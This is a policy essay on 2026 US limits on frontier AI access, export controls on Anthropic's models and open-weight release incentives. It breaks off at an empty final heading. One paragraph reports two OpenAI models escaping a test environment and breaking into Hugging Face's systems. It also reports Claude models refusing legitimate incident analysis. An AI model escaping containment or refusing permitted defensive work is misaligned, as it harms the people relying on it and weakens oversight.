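# US Limits on Public Access to Frontier AI Models and the Incentive to Release Open Weights

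## Why developers sell access to some models and publish others

AI developers usually offer large models to the public either by selling access to models kept on their own servers or by publishing them as files that anyone may download and run. In 2026 the US government began to decide when, and to whom, American developers may offer their frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable of their day. A company that isn't allowed to sell a model seems to have less to lose by giving it away, but how much less depends on why companies sell or publish models.

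### Weights, hosted models and downloads

In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) describes a language model as an enormous collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model predicts text well. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

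A closed model's weights stay on the developer's machines. Customers use the model through an app or through an API, an interface that passes requests from their software to the model, and the developer charges for each request. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Newspapers and politicians often loosely call such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and that the licences for Llama, the model family of Facebook's owner Meta, restrict what users may do. The difference matters little commercially, since the weights alone are enough to run a model without paying its maker.

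Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sells access to its closed models through three channels, according to the investor site inter.capital: the API, fixed-rate contracts that reserve capacity for large firms, and consumer subscriptions at $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavier use. The API brings in the most revenue. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* estimates that business products account for around 80 per cent of revenue.

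API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. If a developer charges $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it returns, a customer who submits a 20,000-token contract and receives a 2,000-token summary pays 30 cents. Each charge is small, but a company's software may send such requests all day. Revenue can also grow when prices fall. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites July figures from Vercel, a firm that helps developers build websites, showing that the average price per token fell 13.6 per cent while token volume rose 59 per cent and spending rose 37 per cent.

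A developer can count tokens, bill customers, refuse requests and close accounts only while requests pass through servers it controls. Once a customer has the weights, the requests go to the customer's own machines or a cloud company's, and the developer can't count them. The developer can still require some users to pay under a licence, but it has to find out who they are.

The developer cannot take the file back either. Code and model sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, as Bengio and colleagues note, but anyone who stored a copy can still run it and post it elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix in an open model, because people running downloaded copies may never install the fix, whereas the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once. A developer that keeps a model closed can still decide to publish it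 later.

### Reasons to keep the weights closed

The simplest reason to sell access to a model is that it earns more per use. A developer can still sell a model after publishing it, but so can any cloud company with spare machines, and competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website that harmless open-weight models cost their users nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. A firm that earns most of its revenue from API charges, as Anthropic does, would lose margin on any model it published.

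Training costs make the loss worse. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the developer spends that money before making any sales. A company that downloads the weights doesn't have to recover that cost, so it can charge less. Anthropic is again the clearest case. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's filing to sell shares, compares revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 with commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Those commitments cover far more than training one model, but a company with commitments that large needs a product it can charge for.

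Developers also keep weights closed to limit misuse. Safeguards on a downloaded model are much easier to remove, because the user can retrain the model on harmful examples or delete the code that blocks such content. In his statement, Amodei gives this as a reason for concern about powerful open-weight models, adding that their makers can hardly monitor use and that weights, once released, "cannot be withdrawn". The misuse he worries about most is biological attack, where he expects defence to take years longer than offence. Anthropic's alternative, according to The Next Web, is Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early access to the company's cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws, but does not give them the weights.

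Critics doubt that safety is the only reason some developers keep their weights private. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that closed-model companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open weights. Days later, Amodei denied that he was protecting his business and said that Anthropic had never called for a ban. The dispute is hard to settle from Anthropic's ordinary conduct, because its commercial interest and its stated fears both favor keeping its weights private. If the company were barred from selling access to a model for a long time and still kept the weights private, with no prospect of revenue from them, its fears would be part of the reason.

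Developers also sell access rather than publish weights to keep their methods from competitors. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its early models but kept both the weights and the training procedures to itself from GPT-3 onwards, and that much of the industry did the same. Published weights give a rival a finished system to study and train further. Hosting a model gives only partial protection, because a rival can buy access and train its own model on the hosted model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, closed weights preserve only a short lead, and protecting methods is a weaker reason for secrecy than it may seem.

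### Reasons to publish

Some firms publish models to increase demand for something else they sell. Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one makes people want more of the other, and computing capacity is a complement of free models. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, is the clearest example. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that free AI increases demand for chips (*Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model*, International Business Times, 2026). *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company spent $6 billion to license the technology of Poolside, an American developer of open-weight models, and to hire about 100 of its engineers. Nvidia gives up little by publishing models because its main income comes from hardware, whichever model a customer runs.

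Publishing a model may also benefit its developer in the longer term, if outside programmers adopt it. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes a remark that open-source software "often becomes an industry standard", and once other companies build on the publisher's technology, the publisher can more easily bring their innovations into its own products. Meta took this approach with Llama, which it published from 2023. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) says Meta's case for Llama was as much about business as safety. However, in April 2026 Meta introduced a new model, Muse Spark, only through its own apps and an API.

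Publishing a model's weights can also help a newcomer enter a market that established sellers hold. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, but it still planned to publish the weights within days. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told Krywko that large hosting companies can then offer the model on machines they have already paid for, so Moonshot reaches customers it could not have served. Moonshot also continues to sell its own API access and subscriptions. American limits on chip sales to China make this arrangement more attractive to Chinese firms, though Chan does not think they fully explain it.

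Outsiders may also improve the models a firm publishes. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight family, posted on Hugging Face alone by August 2026. The count doesn't measure the quality or use of these models, and many may have no users. Alibaba also gains by charging businesses to run Qwen on its cloud.

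Finally, many customers want a model that nobody else can switch off, change or censor. Hugging Face, a large publisher of other people's models, turned to such a model in July 2026 after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. Its engineers first tried to investigate with Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated the analysis of an attack as an attack. The engineers then made progress with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites the incident as an argument for open weights, and adds that local copies keep working when a network fails. Customers who want this independence have to host and maintain the models themselves. Nvidia appeals to the wish for independence by promoting its open models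 with the slogan "own your own intelligence" (Martindale, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, 2026).

It is less clear how much developers earn from publishing models. Firms in the field sell custom adaptation, hosting and software agents, but Brookings concedes that investors have put far less money into them than into OpenAI and Anthropic. Large developers often sell access to some models and publish others. OpenAI sells its frontier models as a service, and in August 2025 it also published gpt-oss, a pair of models each small enough to run on a single high-end chip. Google likewise publishes one family of models and offers its most capable systems only through services it controls. One would expect this pattern if stronger models earn more behind an API, a result that Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) derive in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.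 A government limit on the strongest American models therefore falls mostly on models their developers had already chosen to keep closed.

### Forms of access restriction

An access restriction is a government limit on who may use a model, or when. Some restrictions leave the developer with more of its market than others.

| Restriction | Who may use the model | What the developer can still sell |
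|---|---|---|
| Delay | Nobody among the public until a set date or the end of a review, then everyone | The whole market, but later, when rivals may have caught up |
| Approved users | Organisations on a list | Access for those on the list |
| Nationality bar | People of permitted nationalities | Access for them, if the developer can tell who its users are |
| Ban | Nobody | Nothing from that model |

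Two kinds of limits on access to AI models appeared in the United States within weeks of each other. In June, Lambert and Xu (2026) described both in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*: a new executive order on the review of AI models, which can delay their release, and a government action that barred foreign nationals anywhere from Anthropic's most advanced models. A company can also choose to limit access to approved users, as with Project Glasswing. In what the industry calls a limited preview, a developer combines an approved list with a delay by releasing a model to a small group before everyone else. The nearest American example of a ban is a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development altogether.

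A restriction may cover only hosted access to closed models, or it may also cover published weights. Lambert and Xu feared that rules for closed models would be extended to open weights, by accident or by design, and by late July some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Rules can cover open weights without banning them. Amodei, for example, wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, wants governments to stop frontier development but argues that even this does not require banning open weights.

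A restriction's scope can matter more to a developer than its severity. If a rule stops only the sale of hosted access, the developer can still lawfully put the model into use by publishing its weights. A rule that also covers weights removes that option, whatever the developer's motives for publishing.

### Two claims about what restrictions do

One claim is that American developers keep models closed in order to sell access, so if the government forbids the sale, they lose their reason for secrecy and may as well publish. This is true only if revenue matters more to them than preventing misuse and protecting their methods. They must also expect the ban to last, because a developer that hopes to sell access next year still has a reason to keep its model closed.

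The other claim concerns foreign developers, especially Chinese ones, which are said to publish models partly to undercut American firms that charge for access. By this argument, if US rules hold those firms back, foreign developers will have less competition to undercut, so they will keep more of their models closed and charge for them. This holds only if undercutting is a large part of why they publish. A firm that publishes because it lacks computing capacity, or because it sells cloud services, would still have the same reasons to do so.

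One claim can be true while the other is false. If the US government kept Anthropic's best model off the market for six months, Anthropic might keep the weights private and wait, while Moonshot, with less competition for paying customers, stopped publishing its own. The claim about American developers would then be false and the claim about foreign ones true. If the bar were longer, an American developer might publish its weights at once. Moonshot would then face a free American model when it had expected none, and would find it harder than before to charge for its own.

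## What US rules restrict and what they exempt

The wording of the rules determines whether an American developer could publish a model that it may not sell. Since January 2025, the Biden and Trump administrations have each drawn up controls on frontier models, and both exempted American open weights. Developers cannot rely much on either exemption, because the Biden administration's rule never took effect in practice and the Trump administration has not made its text public.

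### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, in its final week, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad.

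To identify the strongest models without testing each one, BIS used the amount of computing that went into training, which it considered "a reasonable proxy" for performance. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide for its clients, the control began at 10^26 operations. It exempted open weights, however much computing had gone into them, as long as the developer had published them as export law defines publishing. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even those above the 10^26 threshold, according to Thompson Hine (2025), another law firm.

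ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold could rise as developers released larger open models, because the rule again compared closed and open models by training operations. If the largest open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a company could have exported a closed model of 2 × 10^26 without a licence, but not one of 4 × 10^26. If somebody had then published an open model of 5 × 10^26, neither closed model would have needed a licence. Companies would mostly have classified their own models, using BIS guidance or technical opinions from two government bodies, and could have asked BIS for a ruling if unsure.

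This exemption is sensible, because there is little point in stopping a company from shipping a closed model to Brazil when anyone there can download a better one. It also means every strong open release would have loosened the control on everyone's closed models, including the publisher's own. A developer with several models could have published one and exported the weaker ones freely.

How much a developer lost by keeping its weights closed depended on where its customers were. For the United States and 18 allies, BIS would normally approve a licence or require none. For most other countries it would presume to refuse, although companies headquartered in the allied group could use an exception if the recipient met security standards. Closed weights could not go to China or Russia at all, while published weights could go to any of these places. The rule covered only the weights themselves,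 so it did not restrict a developer that kept them on American servers and sold the model's answers to foreign customers. For a company that relies on API revenue, the rule would have been little more than an inconvenience when it wanted to use foreign data centres.

On paper, the rule was harsher for foreign developers. BIS claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on chips under US control, and Gibson Dunn expected this to cover nearly all closed models. A foreign firm could avoid the rule by publishing its model's weights. But Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce its claim abroad, or that foreign developers would even hear of it, so few would probably have published for this reason.

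Companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Two days before the deadline, the bureau, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith (2025) reports that officials promised a formal notice later and told staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The rule is therefore evidence of how one group of officials weighed open and closed weights, but not of how developers behave under such a control, because none of them ever had to comply with it.

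### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with cybersecurity and covers frontier models in one section. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

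Under that section, the director of the National Security Agency decides how strong a model's hacking and cyber-defence abilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind the decision are classified. Agencies then had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

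The order's 30 days run up to the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe them as the period before a model's release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, so a developer could comply and still wait well over a month before selling it to the public.

The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. It covers models based on their cyber abilities, so an open-weight model that passed the threshold would be covered too. Any exemption for open weights had to come from the framework.

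Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 allows agencies to require developers to obtain a licence or any other official permission for new models. The activities it lists include "publication" as well as release, so it appears to cover open weights, but it limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's export powers, and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Section 3(c) did not stop Commerce from using its export powers, ten days after the order was signed, to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most capable models.

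### The unpublished August framework

On 4 August 2026, administration officials went through the finished framework with executives from the leading AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) described it in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, citing people familiar with the matter. Only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking abilities would submit them for testing before release. American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's, would be exempt. Ramkumar's sources expected the review to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might fall outside it. They also thought companies and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

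Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026) added in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the document. However, Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models that avoid review at first may still be reviewed if their capabilities later jump.

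These reports agree, but Xinhua was retelling American coverage and the Journal relied on unnamed sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Without the framework's text, an outsider can't tell whether the exemption is a firm rule or just current practice. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer. In November, The Information reported that officials were still withholding the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

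The government may also have given up little by granting the exemption. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, recounts that Reflection AI, an American startup, asked at a June meeting for open models to have exemptions based on their capabilities. Reflection had not yet released a public model, and Chinese developers had a substantial lead in open weights. The American models that gained the exemption in August were therefore probably too weak for the review to catch most of them. This makes the exemption a poor guide to what officials would do if an American company proposed to publish something as capable as Mythos.

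Observers disagree about whether all this amounts to licensing. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that it does in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but thinks the steps together do. The government used export controls against Anthropic, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the press reported that officials had approved the wider launch. Conner argues that complying with a request is not really voluntary when the government has just punished a competitor. He worries most about secrecy, because officials who apply unpublished standards could favour one company over another without outsiders knowing.

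The opposing case is mainly legal. Section 3(c) disclaims any licensing requirement, the framework is voluntary, and Congress has passed no law that penalises a developer for releasing a model without permission. This differs from a licensing system, in which releasing a model without a licence is itself an offence. But Ramkumar found that industry executives considered it risky to bypass the review, especially if safety concerns arose later. Companies that take this view will act much as they would under a licensing system. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that an administration may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to define that power and let courts review its use.

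For a developer choosing between selling access to a model and publishing its weights, the threat behind the request matters more than the label. So far that threat has been export control, which applies very differently to hosted and published models.

### How export controls reach a hosted model

US export rules cover ordinary exports, in which someone sends or takes a controlled item out of the country, and "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. The law treats a deemed export as an export to the foreign national's home country.

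Either description easily fits a company that hands a foreign customer a disk of unpublished weights, but is harder to apply to a company that hosts a model. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of hosted models typically stay on American servers and only access to their capabilities crosses the border. To restrict that access, Commerce has to treat a prompt and its reply as an export of the model.

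In June, BIS sent a letter requiring a licence to send two Anthropic models out of the country or release them to foreign nationals. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS can send one without first issuing a general rule or putting the product on a public list. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the letter the first US export control on an AI model itself, as opposed to the chips that train it.

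The legal basis looks weak. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals of every country. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither establishes that using a model is the same as receiving it. BIS decided in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2014 opinion in which BIS reached a similar conclusion about software that customers use online without downloading it.

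Commerce's best answer is distillation. If a foreign company can train a rival on a hosted model's replies, then access gives away part of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude that version from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing software a deemed export, it's hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

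The comparison is reasonable, but it holds only if distillation is laborious. Anthropic has repeatedly complained that foreign developers do it systematically, and a court that believed Anthropic might be more sympathetic to Commerce than the essay suggests.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled item, such as a weapon. Just Security also treats answers as a separate problem from weights, because a foreign adversary may get what it needs without having the model. Rozenshtein's theory would support limits on particular answers, but it fits the June letter less well, since Commerce named the models and did not say which controlled items they might help to build.

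The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but the directive had taken effect immediately, without a ruling on whether it was lawful. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Export controls work on a hosted model mainly because it can be turned off by one company that the government can locate and that has a great deal to lose.

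### Why published weights mostly escape

Section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes software and technology that are already public. Once anyone can download a model, sending a copy to Shanghai therefore requires no licence. The Diffusion Rule relied on this exclusion to define open weights.

Enforcement would be close to hopeless in any case. There is no company whose servers hold the only copy, so a letter like Anthropic's would have nobody useful to go to. Reddie gives this as the reason why open-weight models had avoided the Diffusion Rule's licence requirement. Taken together, the law and the practicalities produce an odd pattern:

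| What the developer does | Do export controls apply? | Can officials enforce them? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends unpublished weights abroad | Yes, if BIS requires a licence; the withdrawn Diffusion Rule would have required one for the strongest models | Yes, against the developer |
| Hosts the model in the US and sells access to foreigners | Disputed | Yes, because the developer can switch access off |
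| Has already published the weights | Generally not | Hardly, because others hold copies |

Access to unpublished weights is the clearest case of a technology release, and published weights are the clearest exemption. The rules are harder to apply when a developer uploads weights that are still secret. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights in mid-June, its lawyers would have argued that publication took the model out of the regulations. Commerce would have argued that the upload was itself an unlicensed export, because the letter named the model and covered sending it abroad. Both arguments are reasonable, but the question appears to be untested for model weights, and few companies with billions of dollars in revenue would choose to test it.

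The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that section 734.7 gives Anthropic a plausible defence even for the hosted models. If that were right, publication would offer less of an advantage, because a widely available hosted model would also fall outside the regulations. This argument seems harder to win, because customers of a hosted model never receive the software.

### Entity List, emergency powers and free speech

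The government has other powers it might use against open weights, particularly foreign ones. The best known is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods or technology without a licence. The Wire China (2025) describes how hard it is for a listed firm to buy American products.

The Entity List limits what a listed company can obtain from American suppliers, such as chips, which can make a Chinese developer's next model harder to train. It does not forbid Americans to download the models that the company releases openly. Commerce listed Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and Hugging Face's engineers could still use the company's GLM-5.2 when they investigated the break-in of July 2026. The list doesn't keep American open weights from a listed company either, because the export regulations don't cover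 published files.

Emergency powers reach further. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares a national emergency can restrict dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the statute's Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from these powers. Legion Legaltech argues in its complaint that Fable and its answers qualify. The case for exempting published weights looks stronger, because a file that anyone may copy and study is more like a publication than a paid service is. A court might still decide that a file used mainly to run a machine is not the kind of information Congress meant to exempt.

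This exemption matters most for Chinese models, because limiting them would restrict what Americans receive from abroad. Executive Order 13873, an earlier emergency order, was designed for imports of information technology, so it fits that purpose better than export law. But it draws on the same emergency powers, so anyone challenging a download ban issued under it could invoke the Berman Amendment.

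The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, may limit how these statutes can apply to model weights. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before they publish, and a licence for publishing weights would face that suspicion if weights are speech. Those who think weights are speech argue that developers publish them as information for others to study and build on, and earlier disputes over encryption software gave some support to the idea that code can be speech. Those who disagree argue that nobody reads a trillion numbers and that the purpose of weights is to make a computer do something. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections whichever way courts decide it.

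The uncertainty probably favours publishers a little, because a government that wants to stop publication must expect a constitutional case that it could lose. It need not worry much about free speech when it wants to stop a company from selling a service.

### Publication as a way out of the rules

Taken at face value, these rules give companies a reason to publish model weights, even though publication is the more dangerous form of release in the sense that nobody can undo it. If an American company hosts a new model whose hacking abilities match the best available, it faces a government review of up to 30 days, then a period in which only trusted partners may use the model, and possibly an export letter at any time afterwards. If it publishes the weights instead, the August framework reportedly doesn't apply and foreigners may download the model without a licence.

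Some people who like open models have criticized that asymmetry. In August 2026, Mark MacCarthy argued in Tech Policy Press that banning open weights would be a terrible idea, but that this was no reason to exempt them from the duties meant to reduce AI risks. He was responding to an industry campaign that began because some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation.

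The exemption is most dependable for the models that worry the government least. Nvidia and other developers whose models trail the frontier can easily use it today, but they had little to fear from the review anyway. A company with a frontier model could rely on it less. Officials could quickly revise the unpublished framework, and Xinhua's report suggests that they have already reserved the right to review open models that improve sharply. They could also send an export letter before the company uploaded its model, if they learned of the plan in time.

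Before the framework was finished, Nathan Lambert, who writes about and supports open models, predicted that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Writing on 12 July 2026, he expected this to happen within six months. He thought that an open model would soon match Mythos and that frightened officials would then treat it as they had already treated closed models. He also expected them to relax limits on open models more slowly than limits on closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their makers lobby more effectively.

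Three weeks later the administration exempted American open models, the opposite of what Lambert feared. His forecast could still come true, because it runs until about 12 January 2027. He expected the first restrictions to fall on Chinese models, perhaps only in government use, and the exemption for American models doesn't contradict that. A later review for open models that make a sudden advance would also be close to what he described. But in November Meyers (2026) was still asking, in *Where the Weight Lies*, what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. With about five weeks left, a general ban looks unlikely before the forecast expires.

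Lambert argues against a ban because, if China doesn't ban the same models, criminals can still download them there, and an American ban would mostly stop law-abiding companies. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. For open weights, these might be the cloud companies that run the models or the chips needed to train the next model. A rule for American cloud companies would be much easier to enforce than one for everyone with a copy of the weights, and it would prevent much of a published model's commercial use without restricting the files themselves.

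Several proposals in Congress could change these rules. According to the American Action Forum, the ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill, would give BIS authority to control exports of covered AI systems. BIS could then write a new control on weights, and publishing them would avoid that control only if the exclusion for published items survived. A related bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to foreigners who use advanced chips through the cloud, but it wouldn't affect published weights. Its sponsors thought a new law was necessary, which is some evidence that existing law does not clearly cover remote access to chips or models.

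Just Security observes that export controls on open models would require developers to check who each user was, and a model that can be downloaded only after an identity check is no longer open in the usual sense. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. A law on releases in general would not have this second limitation, and it is closer to what Conner wants from Congress. He would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision, and he would apply the same safeguards to restrictions on open weights. He names two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of the problem.

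Dario Amodei's proposals would leave developers the fewest ways to avoid the rules. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, he reversed Anthropic's earlier position in June 2026 by endorsing binding tests before release and government power to block unsafe models. In his July statement, he called for mandatory testing of both open and closed models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

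The power over training matters most for publication, because every exemption for open weights so far has concerned what a developer does with a finished model. If the government stops a training run, there are no weights to sell or publish, so the developer gains nothing by promising to release them. An American law of this kind would prevent American developers from avoiding restrictions by releasing their weights, but it would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which could still publish theirs.

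## Whether a sales restriction removes the reason to keep weights closed

A developer barred from selling access to a model will publish the weights only if publishing is worth more than waiting. A restriction lowers the value of waiting without raising the value of publishing, and a company that earns nothing from free models may have no good reason to publish or to wait. Economists have studied the choice between open and closed release in some detail. The theories below don't directly cover a sales ban, but adding one is fairly easy.

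### A firm with a lead over free models

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, imagines a technology firm whose AI model is better than the best free one. The firm also owns some of the software applications that could use such a model. In each period it either publishes the model for good or keeps it closed for one more period. The two choices are worth:

- Closed value = profit from the firm's own applications + profit from API sales + the discounted value of the better choice next period
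- Open value = profit from the firm's own applications + the discounted value of the open model next period

A model improves faster when its weights are published, because outside users add their work to the firm's. A firm that publishes gives up API revenue and cannot reverse the decision, but it gets a better model for its own applications. Habibi shows that a firm publishes when its lead over the free model is below a critical level. With a larger lead, it stays closed because customers will pay well for a model that is clearly better than the free one.

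Past releases fit this pattern. In Habibi's data, each 10 points of lead over the best open model, on a common test scored out of 100, was associated with a drop of 10 to 11 percentage points in the chance that the developer published the weights. This is only a correlation, but according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models.

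Suppose the government forbids API sales for one period. The firm's own applications earn about the same whether it publishes or not, so they don't affect the choice. If the firm publishes now, it gains one extra period of outside improvements but gives up API sales in the next period. A firm with a long lead will usually wait, because those future sales are a large part of why it stayed closed. If the ban is permanent, there are no future sales to protect, so the firm should publish however long its lead, provided that outsiders improve the model at all and that publishing costs nothing.

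A sales ban makes publishing weights profitable only if the firm owns applications. A company that sells only API access makes no profit from a better free model. After a permanent ban, it would earn nothing whether it published the weights or not, so even a small cost of publishing would be enough to keep them closed. The claim that a sales ban removes the reason for secrecy fits this kind of company best, but such a company also has the least to gain from openness. Habibi finds that, without a ban, firms owning a moderate share of applications are the most willing to publish, because firms with few applications want the API revenue and firms with many can improve the model without help.

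A ban can also shrink the firm's lead. In Habibi's theory, every customer who uses the free model helps improve it, so a closed firm charges slightly less than it could to keep customers away from the free rival. A sales ban sends all of them to that rival, and if the firm's lead is short enough when the ban ends, the firm will publish its weights even though it is allowed to sell again.

How quickly this would happen depends on how much users improve open models. Habibi estimates that language-model researchers' activity on GitHub rose by 40 to 140 per cent after Meta released the first Llama, but warns that this is not firm proof that the release caused the rise. More activity also doesn't necessarily improve the models. For example, a company that downloads a model to answer customers' emails may contribute nothing to it.

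### Penalties and future customers

Qiu and colleagues study a developer that must pay a penalty if its model is less open than a regulator requires. A sales restriction has a similar effect, since losing $50 million in revenue reduces a closed model's profit as much as a $50 million fine does. In their theory, a penalty too small to change the developer's choice costs it money without making the model more open. Raising both the penalty and the required openness far enough makes the developer withdraw the model.

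Developers withdraw because openness has its own costs. A fully open model is worth εα₁ − α₀ to its developer, where α₀ is the model's original performance, α₁ is its performance after a customer has adapted it, and ε is the benefit to the developer's reputation per unit of performance. Qiu and colleagues subtract α₀ because they assume that documenting a model and managing its risks cost more when the model is stronger. If α₀ is 1, α₁ is 1.5 and ε is 0.1, publishing returns 0.15 and costs 1, so a developer that could not sell such a model would release nothing.

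This probably overstates the cost of publishing. Uploading a file is cheap, and the benefits may include much more than reputation. Still, a restricted developer can also leave the model on its servers without selling or publishing it.

Xu and colleagues are more interested in what happens to customers later. In their theory, a developer sells to a business customer in one period and faces a new rival in the next. The customer learns how to adapt the developer's model by using it, which is a reason to stay. Anything the developer discloses also makes the rival's model easier to adapt, which is a reason to leave. With k for the strength of learning, Q₁ for the customer's effort in the first period and η₁ for the developer's openness, the customer stays if

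kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

When learning is weak, the developer opens fully, charges a high fee while it can and accepts losing the customer. When learning is stronger, it limits its openness to keep the customer. If a government ban prevents the customer from using the model in the first period, use (Q₁) is zero, and the developer can keep the customer only if openness (η₁) is also zero. A developer that expects to sell again would then have more reason for secrecy during the ban than before it.

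Publishing the weights would at least let customers gain experience with the model. But in the cases Xu and colleagues analyse, a fully open developer loses the customer anyway, even if it matches the rival's price. They also assume the two models are equally capable and leave out research spending, so their result applies better to a developer with close competitors than to one whose model is well ahead.

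### An illustrative break-even

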